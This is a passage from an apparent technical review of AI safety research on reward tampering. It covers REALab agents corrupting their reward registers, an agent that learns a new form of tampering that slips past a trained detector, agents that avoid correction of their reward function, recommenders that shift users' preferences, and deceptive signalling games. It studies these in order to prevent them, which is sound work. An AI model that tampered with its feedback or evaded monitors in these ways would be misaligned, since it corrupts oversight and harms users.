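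It is less clear why the decoupled Q-learner still tampered twice as often as the reference agent. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well with neural networks than with a table. Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter that the difference could be noise. The reported variation of less than 3 points makes noise less likely, but two seeds are too few to estimate variation well. Replay could also be a cause, because R2D2 learns from experience that earlier versions of the policy collected, and pooling feedback across changing policies misled the uncorrected learner in the two-action example.

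### A detector that passed its test

Uesato and colleagues compared these agents with agents penalized for tampering, which is the more obvious remedy. They trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled episodes from standard agents and from agents with secure rewards. They then trained a new standard agent, subtracting a penalty from its reward that grew with the detector's estimated probability of tampering. They also ended the episode whenever that probability passed one half, so that the agent could not outweigh the penalty by continuing to tamper.

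The detector looked very good beforehand. It detected every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. It also worked as a training signal when the rewards were secure. Adding it to the reference agent reduced accidental tampering from 6 to 2 per cent and lowered return only slightly, from 14.8 to 14.4.

When rewards were read from the register, the agent trained against the detector ended up tampering in 84 per cent of episodes, with a mean return of 1.2. In 46 per cent of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. The detector plainly did not help, though 84 per cent is not meaningfully worse than the standard agent's 78 per cent, because the standard agent's rate varies so much.

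The detector's perfect score in the earlier test showed only that it recognized the usual way of moving the blocks, because all the tampering in that test came from agents that gained nothing by hiding it. Under the penalty, the new agent learned a different way to move them. It started tampering later than a standard agent does, so a designer who checked early in training could have concluded that the penalty had worked.

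This result comes from one detector, and a better one might have worked for longer. A designer could also keep retraining the detector as the agent's behavior changes, which Uesato and colleagues do not report trying. But the drop in the reference agent's accidental tampering supports their advice to combine a penalty with a training method that removes the incentive to tamper.

### Seek-Avoid

In the second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The standard agent tampered in 68 per cent of episodes and earned a mean return of 1.6. Every approval agent, decoupled or not, almost stopped tampering.

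| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Approval Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 3% | 13.4 |
| Approval policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 1% | 13.7 |
| Secure-feedback reference | 1% | 14.1 |

The supervisor in Seek-Avoid was different, so this result doesn't prove that myopia is enough. Uesato and colleagues trained the approving network with a penalty for tampering, calculated from the true and observed rewards. The agents therefore learned from a supervisor that could detect tampering and penalized it, whereas decoupled approval is meant to work without such a supervisor.

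Without this penalty, the supervisor tampered often in Seek-Avoid when it acted for itself, and so did the agents that learned from it. The researchers give no rates for those runs. The result shows a limit of decoupling, because a decoupled agent at best learns to do what its supervisor approves of. If the supervisor does not mark down a route that runs through the registers, the agent will take it. In Unlock Door, the supervisor itself disturbed the blocks in only 6 per cent of episodes, which left room for a decoupled agent to show little tampering.

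Part of the rise in return from 10.2 to 11.9 in Unlock Door may not come from reduced tampering. In Seek-Avoid, adding the correction to decoupled Q-learning raised the return from 11.6 to 13.4, although there was hardly any tampering to remove. The correction also makes the network learn faster about rarely queried actions, which may help with the task even without tampering.

### A thousand random problems

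Two training runs per agent are too few to show how reliable a method is, but small problems take so little compute that many can be run. Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 of them, each with ten states and four actions. They drew the rewards and the effects of actions at random, then added random corruption on a larger scale than the rewards. A Q-learner trained on the uncorrupted version of each problem supplied the approval. An agent succeeded if its true return was more than 80 per cent of the supervisor's.

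Decoupled policy gradients succeeded on all 1,000 problems and ordinary approval policy gradients on 35 per cent. On average, the ordinary agents received more observed approval than the decoupled ones but less true approval, so they failed because they were maximizing corrupted approval rather than because they learned poorly. Since the decoupled method had no failures on 1,000 randomly drawn problems, its failure rate on problems of this kind is probably below about 0.3 per cent.

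The result is strong, but only for a narrow class of problems. The corruption appears to be a fixed amount for each state, which is the case the proof covers. A table with ten states also leaves out most of what could go wrong in a neural network, such as a change to one action's score also changing another's. The random problems therefore confirm that the algorithm does what the theory predicts in this simple setting, and evidence that it does so elsewhere has to come from the REALab tasks.

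### How far the REALab results can be trusted

Uesato and colleagues suspect that REALab violates the proof's assumption about corruption. If so, the low tampering rate of decoupled policy gradients is more encouraging than a confirmation of the proof would be, because it suggests that the method works even when the assumption does not fully hold. But they do not measure how far REALab departs from the assumption, so it is unclear how large a departure the method can handle.

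The departure may be mild, because random movements in REALab often displace a register in a way that shifts every reading by the same amount for the rest of the episode. For an approval agent, such a shift adds noise but doesn't change which action scores highest. The researchers also trained two imitation agents, which receive the number of the action a demonstrator would take, so a shift makes that number refer to a different action. Both imitation agents earned 14.0 with secure feedback, but with registers one earned roughly half as much and the other roughly a quarter. REALab's most common accident therefore preserves the ranking of approval scores, and a world where accidents changed that ranking would be a harder test for approval agents.

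The threshold of 10.0 could also leave some tampering uncounted. Approval is the difference between one small movement's estimated value and the average, and the task's total return is only about 15, so most approvals must be far smaller than 10. A shift of 5 could be much larger than a typical approval and still not count as tampering. The decoupled agents probably did little of this, because their returns were good, but the tampering rates alone don't rule it out.

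The supervisor in the REALab experiments was a neural network that answered instantly, never tired, and had learned the task from the true rewards, which a designer in the real world would not have. It could also score actions the agent never took as easily as those it did, which a person often could not. An agent in REALab can corrupt the record of the supervisor's judgement but not the judgement itself, whereas a person can be flattered or worn down. The experiments therefore resemble an assistant that rewrites its ratings file more than one that changes what its user wants.

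The amount of feedback was also far more than people could give. At one answer per second without a break, 100 million answers would take more than three years. Many of the runs levelled off well before the end, and Uesato and colleagues wanted to know where training settles rather than how quickly. They acknowledge that the methods might compare differently with less data. The results for decoupling could easily change, since it relies on averaging out the noise that tampering adds.

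Finally, removing the incentive to tamper did not eliminate tampering. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients still tampered in about 6 per cent of episodes, as the reference agent did, and Shah reads this remaining tampering as accidental. It does little harm in REALab because every episode starts with the blocks back in position, but the same rate would be a poor result for a system whose feedback mechanism nobody can reset.

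### Later uses of the idea

Papers that cite decoupled approval seem to discuss it without replicating the REALab results or training a language model with the method, although code or informal write-ups may exist elsewhere. To replicate the results, outside researchers would probably have had to rebuild the environment, since Kumar and colleagues described REALab as an internal platform when they announced the work.

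The argument reached language models in a looser form. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared training a model on its final answers with training it on the individual steps of its reasoning. They describe decoupling as "a particularly pure version" of feedback on steps. But the protection they describe for feedback on single actions comes from myopia alone. The user still rates the action the system took, so training still reinforces tampering within the same step. The paper presents avoiding tampering as an untested motivation, and school mathematics gave little chance to test this because a model can't influence an answer key.

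The closest experiment with language models is by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. They scored each action by having a frozen model finish the task from there, and the unwanted behaviour came back. They call this scheme conceptually related to decoupled approval, but its score depends on what the taken action leads to, whereas decoupled approval asks for a judgement of a separately drawn action. The result is a reason to be careful about letting outcomes back into approval, but it doesn't change the REALab findings.

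Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as a special case of path-specific objectives. In their account, changing the training set-up so that an action can't affect its own feedback is one way to estimate what the action achieves through the permitted paths alone.

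## The blocked footpath: optimizing only the permitted effects of an action

Current-reward-function optimization and decoupled approval both protect the process that produces an agent's feedback. A designer may also want to keep an agent from earning reward by changing other things, such as its users' beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives for this more general problem. The designer picks a part of the world to protect, and training counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through that part.

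### Delicate states and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs a recommender system should be rewarded for, and a system that tried to change them could easily do harm.

A reward can be hard to specify for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible beliefs, or the designers may have one in mind but not trust themselves to describe it. They may have a good reward function that they can't enforce, because an agent that rewrites the function can also delete the penalty for rewriting it. Sometimes the law forbids the influence. A trading program's profit is easy to measure, but deliberately moving the market price may count as market manipulation. Designers may also want to keep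 roles apart, just as judges apply the law without weighing political consequences.

Even if the delicate state is left out of the reward function, the agent still has a reason to influence it if it affects something else that earns reward. This can happen even with a well-chosen goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI system that has a correctly specified goal of human welfare and treats that goal as settled. The system has no reason to wipe people out, but it could still gain by making them less likely to override it, and it could do this without harming anyone.

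Farquhar and colleagues split the state of a Markov decision process into a robust part $S_t$ and a delicate part $Z_t$. Both parts can affect the reward, and each can affect the other at the next step.

Removing the incentive to influence $Z$ makes an agent safe only if a third condition holds, which is that the delicate state is stable. Actions not aimed at a stable state are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet.

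### Effects along chosen paths

The objective comes from a question in medicine. A birth-control pill can cause thrombosis through a chemical it produces in the blood. The pill also lowers the risk of thrombosis by a second path, because it prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* uses this standard case and defines the effect along one path, roughly, as how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if the change travelled only along that path.

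Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, made the idea precise. Let $X$ be the cause, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ a variable between them. Let $\bar x$ be a default value of $X$, and $Z_{\bar x}$ the value that $Z$ takes under that default. The effect of changing $X$ to $x$ that doesn't pass through $Z$ is

$$Y_{x,\,Z_{\bar x}} - Y_{\bar x}$$

In the pill example, the first term is a woman's outcome if she takes the pill but her pregnancy status is what it would have been without it. The second term is her outcome if she doesn't take it.

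In larger diagrams, Pearl works arrow by arrow. Each variable depends on chance and on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. It is computed from a parent's new value if the arrow from that parent is permitted, and from the value the parent would have had under the default if the arrow is blocked. The path-specific effect of $x$ is its total effect in this altered model.

Farquhar and colleagues turn this into an objective for choosing the action at step $t$. They fix a default action $\bar a$ and the policy $\pi$ that the agent expects to follow afterwards, so that only one decision is left to analyse. From step $t$ on, they block two kinds of arrow:

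- from each action to the next delicate state
- from each robust state to the next delicate state

Blocking only the first kind would leave an indirect route open. An agent trying to clear a footpath might put up a "path closed" sign instead of pushing anybody. The sign is part of the robust state, but it makes people leave.

With both kinds blocked, the delicate variables take the values $Z_{\bar a}$ whatever the agent does. If $U$ is the return, the path-specific effect of action $a$ is therefore

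$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}} - U_{\pi,\,\bar a}$$

The second term is the same for every candidate action, so the agent only has to maximize the expected value of the first:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

This is the return the agent would get if it took action $a$ but the delicate state developed as it would have under the default action.

An agent that is optimal for this objective in the real world makes the same choices as an ordinary agent would in a world that matched the altered diagram, so it has the incentives of the altered diagram. That diagram has no directed path from the action to the delicate state, so by the path criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The agent can still respond to the delicate state, because the arrows out of it remain.

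### An ice cream and a person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is a riverside path where a person is standing. The agent has three possible actions.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
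| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Push the person | The person lands in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a designer could just penalize pushing in a case this simple, but the example stands in for cases where nobody can write the penalty. They use a penalty of 11 only to grade the results, which gives the standard agent a score of −1.

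For the path-specific agent, the person's position is the delicate state, and the default is that the person stays on the path. Pushing gains nothing, because the objective scores the rest of the plan as if the person were still there and the short way were still blocked. The long way is worth 1, so the agent takes it, earns 1, and also scores 1 on the graded scale.

If the agent pushes first and then takes the long way, the objective gives that plan 0 + 1 = 1, the same as taking the long way at once. A penalty for delay has to break the tie. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the plan that starts with a push is worth only 0.9. So the agent leaves the person alone because pushing wastes a step, and the objective does not penalize the push itself.

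The third agent is a path-specific agent that picks a random action 10 per cent of the time. It averages 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues don't show the calculation, but the number comes out if a random pick falls equally on the two actions that would have any effect. The agent then pushes the person by accident on 5 per cent of first moves. At the next step it finds the person in the river, takes that as its new starting point, and heads down the short way unless another random pick sends it the long way round:

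$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 1) \approx 1.43$$

Farquhar and colleagues think designers will often want this. The person is already in the river, and taking the long way wouldn't get them out. On the graded scale, the agent averages 0.9. By the same arithmetic, an agent that stuck to the long way after an accident would average about 0.5. The same flexibility lets a recommender adapt to users whose tastes have changed on their own.

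That defence is only partly convincing. The graded scale gives no credit for helping the person out, so an agent that walks past scores no worse than one that helps. The objective also treats somebody the agent has just knocked into the river like somebody who went for a swim. Clumsiness even increases the reward. An agent that acts at random 20 per cent of the time would average 1.81, so a company that compared its trained agents by reward would keep the clumsier one. Exploiting the change seems fine if the agent didn't cause it, or if accidents are rare and nobody can undo them. Exploiting it is a fault if the agent could have repaired the damage.

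### Choosing the default

The objective depends on how the delicate state would have evolved under the default, which the designer has to choose. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three defaults.

| Default | Value given to the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | What it would become if a trusted policy took over now | A simulation of the whole system |
| Assumed drift | What a fixed rule predicts from its present value | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
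| Frozen value | Its present or initial value | A record of that value |

They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and the other two rougher substitutes. The three differ when the person on the footpath is about to finish a phone call and walk on. An agent with a frozen default takes the long way, because it plans as if the person will never move. If the trusted policy is to wait, a good simulation predicts that the person will leave, so the agent can wait for the short way to open. With an assumed drift, the outcome depends on the designer's guess about how long phone calls last. If the guess is too short, the ice cream will melt while the agent waits at the blocked path.

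A bad default can make the agent incompetent even though it has no incentive to push. Suppose the designer wrongly sets the default to "in the river". The short way is then worth 10 in the calculation, so the agent keeps trying to walk down a path that a person is still blocking, and earns nothing.

Pearl draws a similar distinction using a drug that causes headaches and works only in combination with aspirin. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug's natural effect is its effect when aspirin is held at the amount the patient would take without the drug. That amount is none, so the drug has no natural effect. Its controlled effect is its effect when aspirin is held at some chosen dose, and in that case the drug works. A trusted-policy default gives a natural effect, while a frozen value gives a controlled one, unless the delicate state would have stayed at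 that value anyway. A designer who freezes the state therefore has to choose the value carefully, because it can determine whether an action seems useful at all.

The designer also has to choose when to freeze the person's position. The agent with random actions exploited its accident because it updated its default when the person moved. If the designer had frozen the position at the start of the episode, the agent would have kept taking the long way, even if the person had left of their own accord. If the agent updates the default at every step, small side effects can add up, because each new default includes the effects of earlier steps.

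The imputed value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the action can again affect the agent's reward through the blocked path. This happens, for example, when the value comes from a model of users' preferences that learns from users the agent has already influenced. Farquhar and colleagues add that the usual convergence proofs apply only if the default does not depend on the policy being trained.

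### Why experiments can't supply the answer

Computing the objective exactly requires knowing what action $a$ does to the robust state and what $\bar a$ would have done to the delicate state on the same occasion. Ordinary experiments can provide this for a single step if no hidden factor affects both states, but not for several steps. In the single-step case, the designer tries $\bar a$ on some occasions to see how the delicate state responds, tries $a$ on others to see how everything else responds, and combines the results.

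*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the exact condition for determining a path-specific effect from experiments. For example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading to treatment with antibiotics, which also affect survival. To find AZT's effect on survival without the part that goes through the antibiotics, we have to give pneumonia the value it has with AZT where it affects survival directly, but the value it would have without AZT where it determines the antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. No set of experiments can determine the effect if there is a recanting witness, but experiments are enough if there is none and there are no hidden common causes.

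In a decision process with a delicate state, the next robust state $S_1$ is a recanting witness. It must take its value under the real action where it affects the reward, and its value under the default where it affects the later delicate state $Z_2$. (Farquhar and colleagues print the condition the wrong way round, but their conclusion is right.)

The proof in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* uses two models that give identical results in every experiment. This report illustrates them with a recommender, an example that is not in the paper. The system shows each user either a quiz (the default) or a news item. Some users return the next day, and those who return form a habit. Returning is part of the robust state, and the habit is part of the delicate state. The system earns a reward of 1 if a user both returns and has the habit. Each model describes a population made up of three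 equally common types of user.

| Type | First population comes back after | Second population comes back after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | News only | Quiz or news |
| 2 | Quiz only | Quiz only |
| 3 | Quiz only | Neither |

In both populations, two-thirds of users come back after a quiz and one-third after a news item, so a trial that shows each user one or the other can't distinguish the populations. But the path-specific value of the news item is the share of users who come back after the news and would have formed the habit after the quiz. That share is zero in the first population and one-third in the second. Showing each user both items wouldn't reliably distinguish the populations either, because seeing one item might change how a user responds to the next. Pearl makes the same point about patients, who can't be both treated and untreated.

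A simulator solves the problem because the designer can run the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers, changing only the item, and compare the responses. Farquhar and colleagues say that without a simulator, the objective can be identified under further assumptions, such as counterfactual independence. Here, that would mean that a user's response to the news carries no information about how the same user would have responded to the quiz. The value would then be $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$, which is wrong for both populations. From the trial results alone, the designer can conclude only that the value lies between 0 and 1/3.

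Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, where the effect can be identified even with a recanting witness. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids comparing one person's real and hypothetical responses, and is limited to questions that a future randomized trial could answer. But its answers can differ from Pearl's when there is a recanting witness, so it isn't a ready substitute for an objective that covers several steps.

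As long as the imputed values don't depend on the agent's action, the agent has no incentive to influence the delicate state, however wrong those values are. Inaccurate values instead make the agent worse at its task, as with the agent that walked into a blocked path. This is an advantage over a detector, because training exploits a detector's errors. But for a system that deals with people, a usable estimate still requires a model of how those people would have changed without the system, and a way to observe things like beliefs.

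### How well the earlier designs fit

Farquhar and colleagues claim that several earlier proposals are special cases of their objective, each with its own delicate state and default. They also credit Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal to maximize a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel. That proposal mostly dealt with single decisions.

| Earlier design | Delicate state | Default | Fit |
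|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | Reward function | Frozen at its present value | Good if the agent ignores later changes, otherwise partial |
| Counterfactual reward function | Reward function | What it would become under a safe policy | Good, if both start the hypothetical run at the same point |
| Frozen model of preferences | User's preferences | Frozen at their original value | Good, if the data predate the agent's influence |
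| Decoupled approval | Feedback mechanism | A fresh sample from the agent's own policy | Good for a single step, with exceptions |
| Moving learners between environments | The situation a learner meets | Whatever another learner left behind | Partial, since learners return to the same environments |

For current-reward-function optimization, the claim holds only if the agent ignores later changes to its reward function. A path-specific objective cuts the arrows into the delicate state, so everything downstream, including the agent's own later actions, depends on the frozen value. An agent that considers the changes scores outcomes with its current reward function but predicts its later actions using the changed one, so it can still gain by avoiding a correction. Farquhar and colleagues don't distinguish between these two versions.

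The path-specific objective also applies more broadly. Current-reward-function optimization requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. The path-specific objective doesn't require this, because it also holds the function fixed wherever other people might react to it.

For decoupled approval, Farquhar and colleagues treat the feedback mechanism as the delicate state and the agent's current policy as the trusted policy. The query action is then the action under evaluation, and the taken action is the default. Normally the agent carries out the action under evaluation, and somebody has to work out what the default would have done. Decoupled approval needs no simulator because the agent actually carries out the default, which puts the feedback mechanism in the default state, and the supervisor judges what the query action would have achieved.

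But a default that follows the agent's current policy breaks the rule that the default shouldn't depend on the policy being trained. Policy-gradient training on fresh data still works despite this, but the uncorrected Q-learner failed because it pooled feedback from periods when its policy, and therefore its default, was different.

The current policy may not deserve trust either. When tampering adds a bonus only to queries about tampering, decoupled training backfires if the agent tampers too often. In terms of path-specific objectives, the current policy is then a bad default, because too many of the answers arrive through a mechanism that has already been corrupted. If a trusted policy that never tampers chose which actions to take, the bonus would never appear, and training would favour the good action over tampering from any starting point where the agent still asks about both. However,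 the trusted policy would then do the work during training instead of the agent.

The match also holds for only one step. A path-specific objective keeps the delicate state at its default for the rest of the episode, whereas decoupled approval leaves the supervisor to judge later consequences. If the supervisor approves of an addictive game because the user will be easier to please next week, an effect that passes through the user's tastes counts toward the agent's objective.

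### What an agent without the incentive may still do

Having no incentive to influence something is different from not influencing it or keeping it unchanged. Suppose the person on the footpath starts to walk away. An agent rewarded for keeping their position constant has a reason to stop them. An agent penalized for any change it causes would let them go, and would also slow down to avoid bumping into them. A path-specific agent would let them go too, but would not try to avoid bumping into them unless a collision would delay it.

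In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) connect the first of these to intention. In their simplest definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. By this test, the standard agent on the footpath intends the person to end up in the river, because it wouldn't push them if they were already there.

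Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend to cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and that the intention is possible in any diagram with such a path. The same criterion applies to instrumental control incentives, so a path-specific objective removes both the incentive and the intention, provided that the agent acts on that objective.

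The result covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent is wider and includes almost certain side effects, such as the car burning, which Bob knew would happen. An agent trained on a path-specific objective can knowingly cause any amount of harm as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalized by the content they find most interesting. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's beliefs would still show it repeatedly because it is interesting.

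Stability is supposed to exclude such cases. Harmless outcomes can't prove it, however many there are, though one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour disproves it. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is plausible for things that designers can isolate, such as the code of a reward function, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The first kind is much more likely to be stable. A recommender that shows millions of people what they find most interesting may push many of them in the same direction, and competing pressures don't obviously cancel that out. In their recommender experiment, even a policy that chose topics at random shifted users' preferences.

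Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test for intention that needs no access to an agent's objective. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently, which would indicate that it had intended the outcome. When they tried this on the language model GPT-4, it told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help, but gave advice about aspirin instead when the user added that an ambulance was on its way. By the test, it had intended the user to get help. But it also translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to know how to make the explosive already. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed to the model what it was translating, or changed the balance between being helpful and harmless. A designer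 using the test to check a path-specific agent would face the same difficulty, since it is hard to guarantee an outcome in a prompt without changing anything else.

Cutting a path can also remove influence that people want. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained agents on two small games in which one player sends a signal and another responds. In the first, the signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. It earns 2 if the other player doesn't attack, plus another 1 if it makes the move that suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. The other player attacks whenever the signaller retreats. Always defending earns the signaller 2.9 on average but deceives the other player when the signaller is weak. Retreating when weak is honest and lowers the average to 2.8. The path-specific objective excludes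 the signaller's influence on the other player, so the agent is trained only to choose the move that suits its type, and it learns the honest policy.

In the second game, the signaller reports a number that only it can see, and the other player bets on that number. Sometimes the signaller would earn more if the bet were wrong. All its reward comes through the other player's decision, so when the objective excludes effects through that decision, every policy scores the same and the signaller learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues point out that this kind of path-specific objective rules out teaching and persuading people as well as deceiving them.

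Their alternative, shielding, tests each new policy against a formal definition of deception and rejects those that fail. It found the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from and checked every possible situation, which amounts to having a perfect detector. Sahbane and colleagues warn that exhaustive checking may be impossible in larger problems, and shielding would then have the usual weakness of an imperfect detector.

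The second game is difficult because its diagram uses the same arrow, from the signaller's message to the other player's decision, for both true and false reports, so a designer can't block one without blocking the other. A finer diagram might separate them, for instance by adding a variable for whether the other player's resulting belief is true. But the designer would then have to observe that variable, and Farquhar and colleagues list observing psychological states among the hardest parts of applying their method. They also consider deciding what is delicate an ethical question, which can't be answered with a causal diagram.

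## Content recommendation: selection between models and drifting user preferences

An ordinary gradient update does not reward a recommender for changing what its users will like next week. But developers often train several versions of a model and keep those that perform best, and this selection can reward such influence. Krueger and colleagues showed this in a simulation of news recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues later tested path-specific objectives in the same simulation. The objectives removed the incentive to shift users' preferences, but the preferences still drifted.

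### How selection rewards a predictable audience

In the simulation, ten types of user choose among ten types of article. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often its members visit, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$. When the recommender puts article type $\hat y$ at the top of a visitor's page, both change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y} \qquad\qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + \alpha_2$$

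The program then rescales that user type's interests to keep their overall size the same. People visit more often if they see articles they like, and they come to like whatever they see. The second rule imitates the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more if they have seen it before. Loyalty changes faster than interests, with $\alpha_1$ at 0.03 and $\alpha_2$ at 0.003.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article type the current visitor will pick. Its gradient step treats the visitor and the choice as given data, so it only improves predictions for the present audience.

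Twenty of these networks train in parallel, each with its own copy of the audience. Every ten steps, population-based training replaces the parameters of the least accurate fifth with those of the most accurate fifth. Suppose two networks start out equally good at predicting, but one happens to show sport more consistently. Its users grow fonder of sport, which makes their choices easier to predict. If that network reaches 53 per cent accuracy while the other is at 50 (invented figures), its parameters may replace the other's, and the other's audience then starts seeing more sport too.

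Selection can favor networks that change their users even if no network has learned that doing so improves its performance. The networks only have to differ, by chance, in how much they change users. Selection can also work through loyalty, since a network that pleases predictable types of user more than others ends up with more predictable visitors.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would act on it. In their terms, the incentive to reshape the audience exists from the start, and adding selection can reveal it without changing the performance measure.

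### Two small tests

A recommender might fail to exploit its audience only because the problem is hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore wrote two tests so easy that a learner should act on any incentive it can detect.

The first is a prediction task with two noisy targets. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if the learner ignores its influence on them. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the noise in the other disappears at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on its own target, so it reduces total error over time if the other target's variance is larger than 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it reduces its error this way.

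The second test is the prisoner's dilemma that the Q-learner played against its own previous move. A myopic learner should always defect. Policy-gradient learners without selection almost always passed this test, and plain gradient learners almost always passed the prediction task. With population-based training, both kinds often failed, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an outlier that happens to favor future reward, and frequent selection gives it more chances to spread.

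Selection favoured cooperation even when it took place after every step and was based only on that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the same correlation between past and present moves that misled their Q-learner. In their example, one of five cooperating agents, each earning 0, switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so selection replaces another agent with a copy of it. If we continue the example a few steps beyond the paper, both defectors end up playing against their own past defections and earning −0.5, and selection replaces them one at a time until all five agents cooperate again.

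A longer horizon can produce the same failure by itself. Agents still learned to cooperate when selection was replaced with an outer loop that adjusted the policy to raise total reward over an interval, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

The remedy is to swap learners between copies of the environment after every step, as the researchers did with their Q-learner. If an agent cooperates, the benefit then raises the score of the next agent to arrive, which is a competitor, so selection no longer favours the cooperator. With swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without selection, although in populations of ten with selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

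### More drift at the same accuracy

In the recommender simulation, Krueger and colleagues compared 20 runs with selection and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Selection made the networks more accurate, and made them accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and by more overall, and sped up changes in the mix of visitors. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up nearly all the visitors.

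A more accurate recommender can cause more drift even if selection doesn't reward drift, because it shows each user their favourite topic more often, which in this simulation strengthens the preference. Comparing networks of equal accuracy is therefore a better test of whether selection rewarded drift. Networks trained with selection had shifted their audiences more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less when it was below, perhaps because they reached a given accuracy earlier and had had less time to change their audiences. The pattern held when the researchers varied the rates of change, provided that the user types started out about equally common and that loyalty changed faster than interests.

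A company can also create a long horizon without copying any models. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses recommenders that pick the video with the highest predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as how long the user will keep watching in that session. Although such a system appears myopic because it makes one choice at a time, the watching time it learns to predict depends on the videos that its earlier version showed next. Each round of retraining therefore estimates the long-term value of the current policy, and picking the top prediction improves on that policy. These are the two alternating steps of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that a long-horizon learner would find. In practice, estimates are rough and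 audiences change for other reasons, so nobody knows how closely deployed systems match this analysis.

### Scoring models as if preferences had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as the delicate state because they assumed that a service may earn loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to change tastes. They kept the ten user types, ten article types and 20 environments, and made ten recommendations at each step to speed up computation. Each run lasted 2,000 steps with selection every ten steps, for 200 rounds of copying. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

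Their change affects only the score used for selection. The gradient updates stay as they were, but a network no longer gets credit for its users' altered interests. Following the three kinds of default for path-specific objectives, the score used one of these instead:

- the interests users had at the start
- assumed interests, in which each user type's favourite topic gains slightly at every step
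- simulated interests, calculated as if a recommender that picks topics at random had served the same users

A network that has made its audience fonder of sport is now scored on users who never went through that change, so it loses its advantage.

All three versions reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary selection, and the simulated one did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same. Loyalty drifted as much as before, as the designers intended, since they hadn't protected it. Each version's added training time was small, at less than 15 per cent, but the researchers had written the simulator and could read and reset its users' interests at will.

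Some of the reduction may come from a path missing from the causal diagram. The networks still learn from the choices of their actual, changed users, so a network whose audience has stayed close to its original tastes gets training data that better suits the frozen score, and selection should favour it. This would create a mild incentive to preserve tastes, and the experiment did not separate its effect from that of removing the incentive to change them.

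Farquhar and colleagues also tried swapping the networks between audiences. At first this seemed to reduce drift, because a network that meets a different audience at every step learns slowly, and a recommender that predicts badly doesn't consistently show a user the same topic. But the varied data also kept the networks from fitting the quirks of one audience, so later in training they became more accurate, showed users their favourite topics more often, and ended up causing more drift.

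Swapping audiences weakens the incentive but does not remove it. With 20 audiences, a network returns to the first one after 20 steps and can benefit from changes it made earlier. The audiences also become less alike during training, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for the next. Krueger and colleagues had already found that swapping failed in the recommender, although it worked in their two tests. In their runs with selection, swapping did not significantly change the drift.

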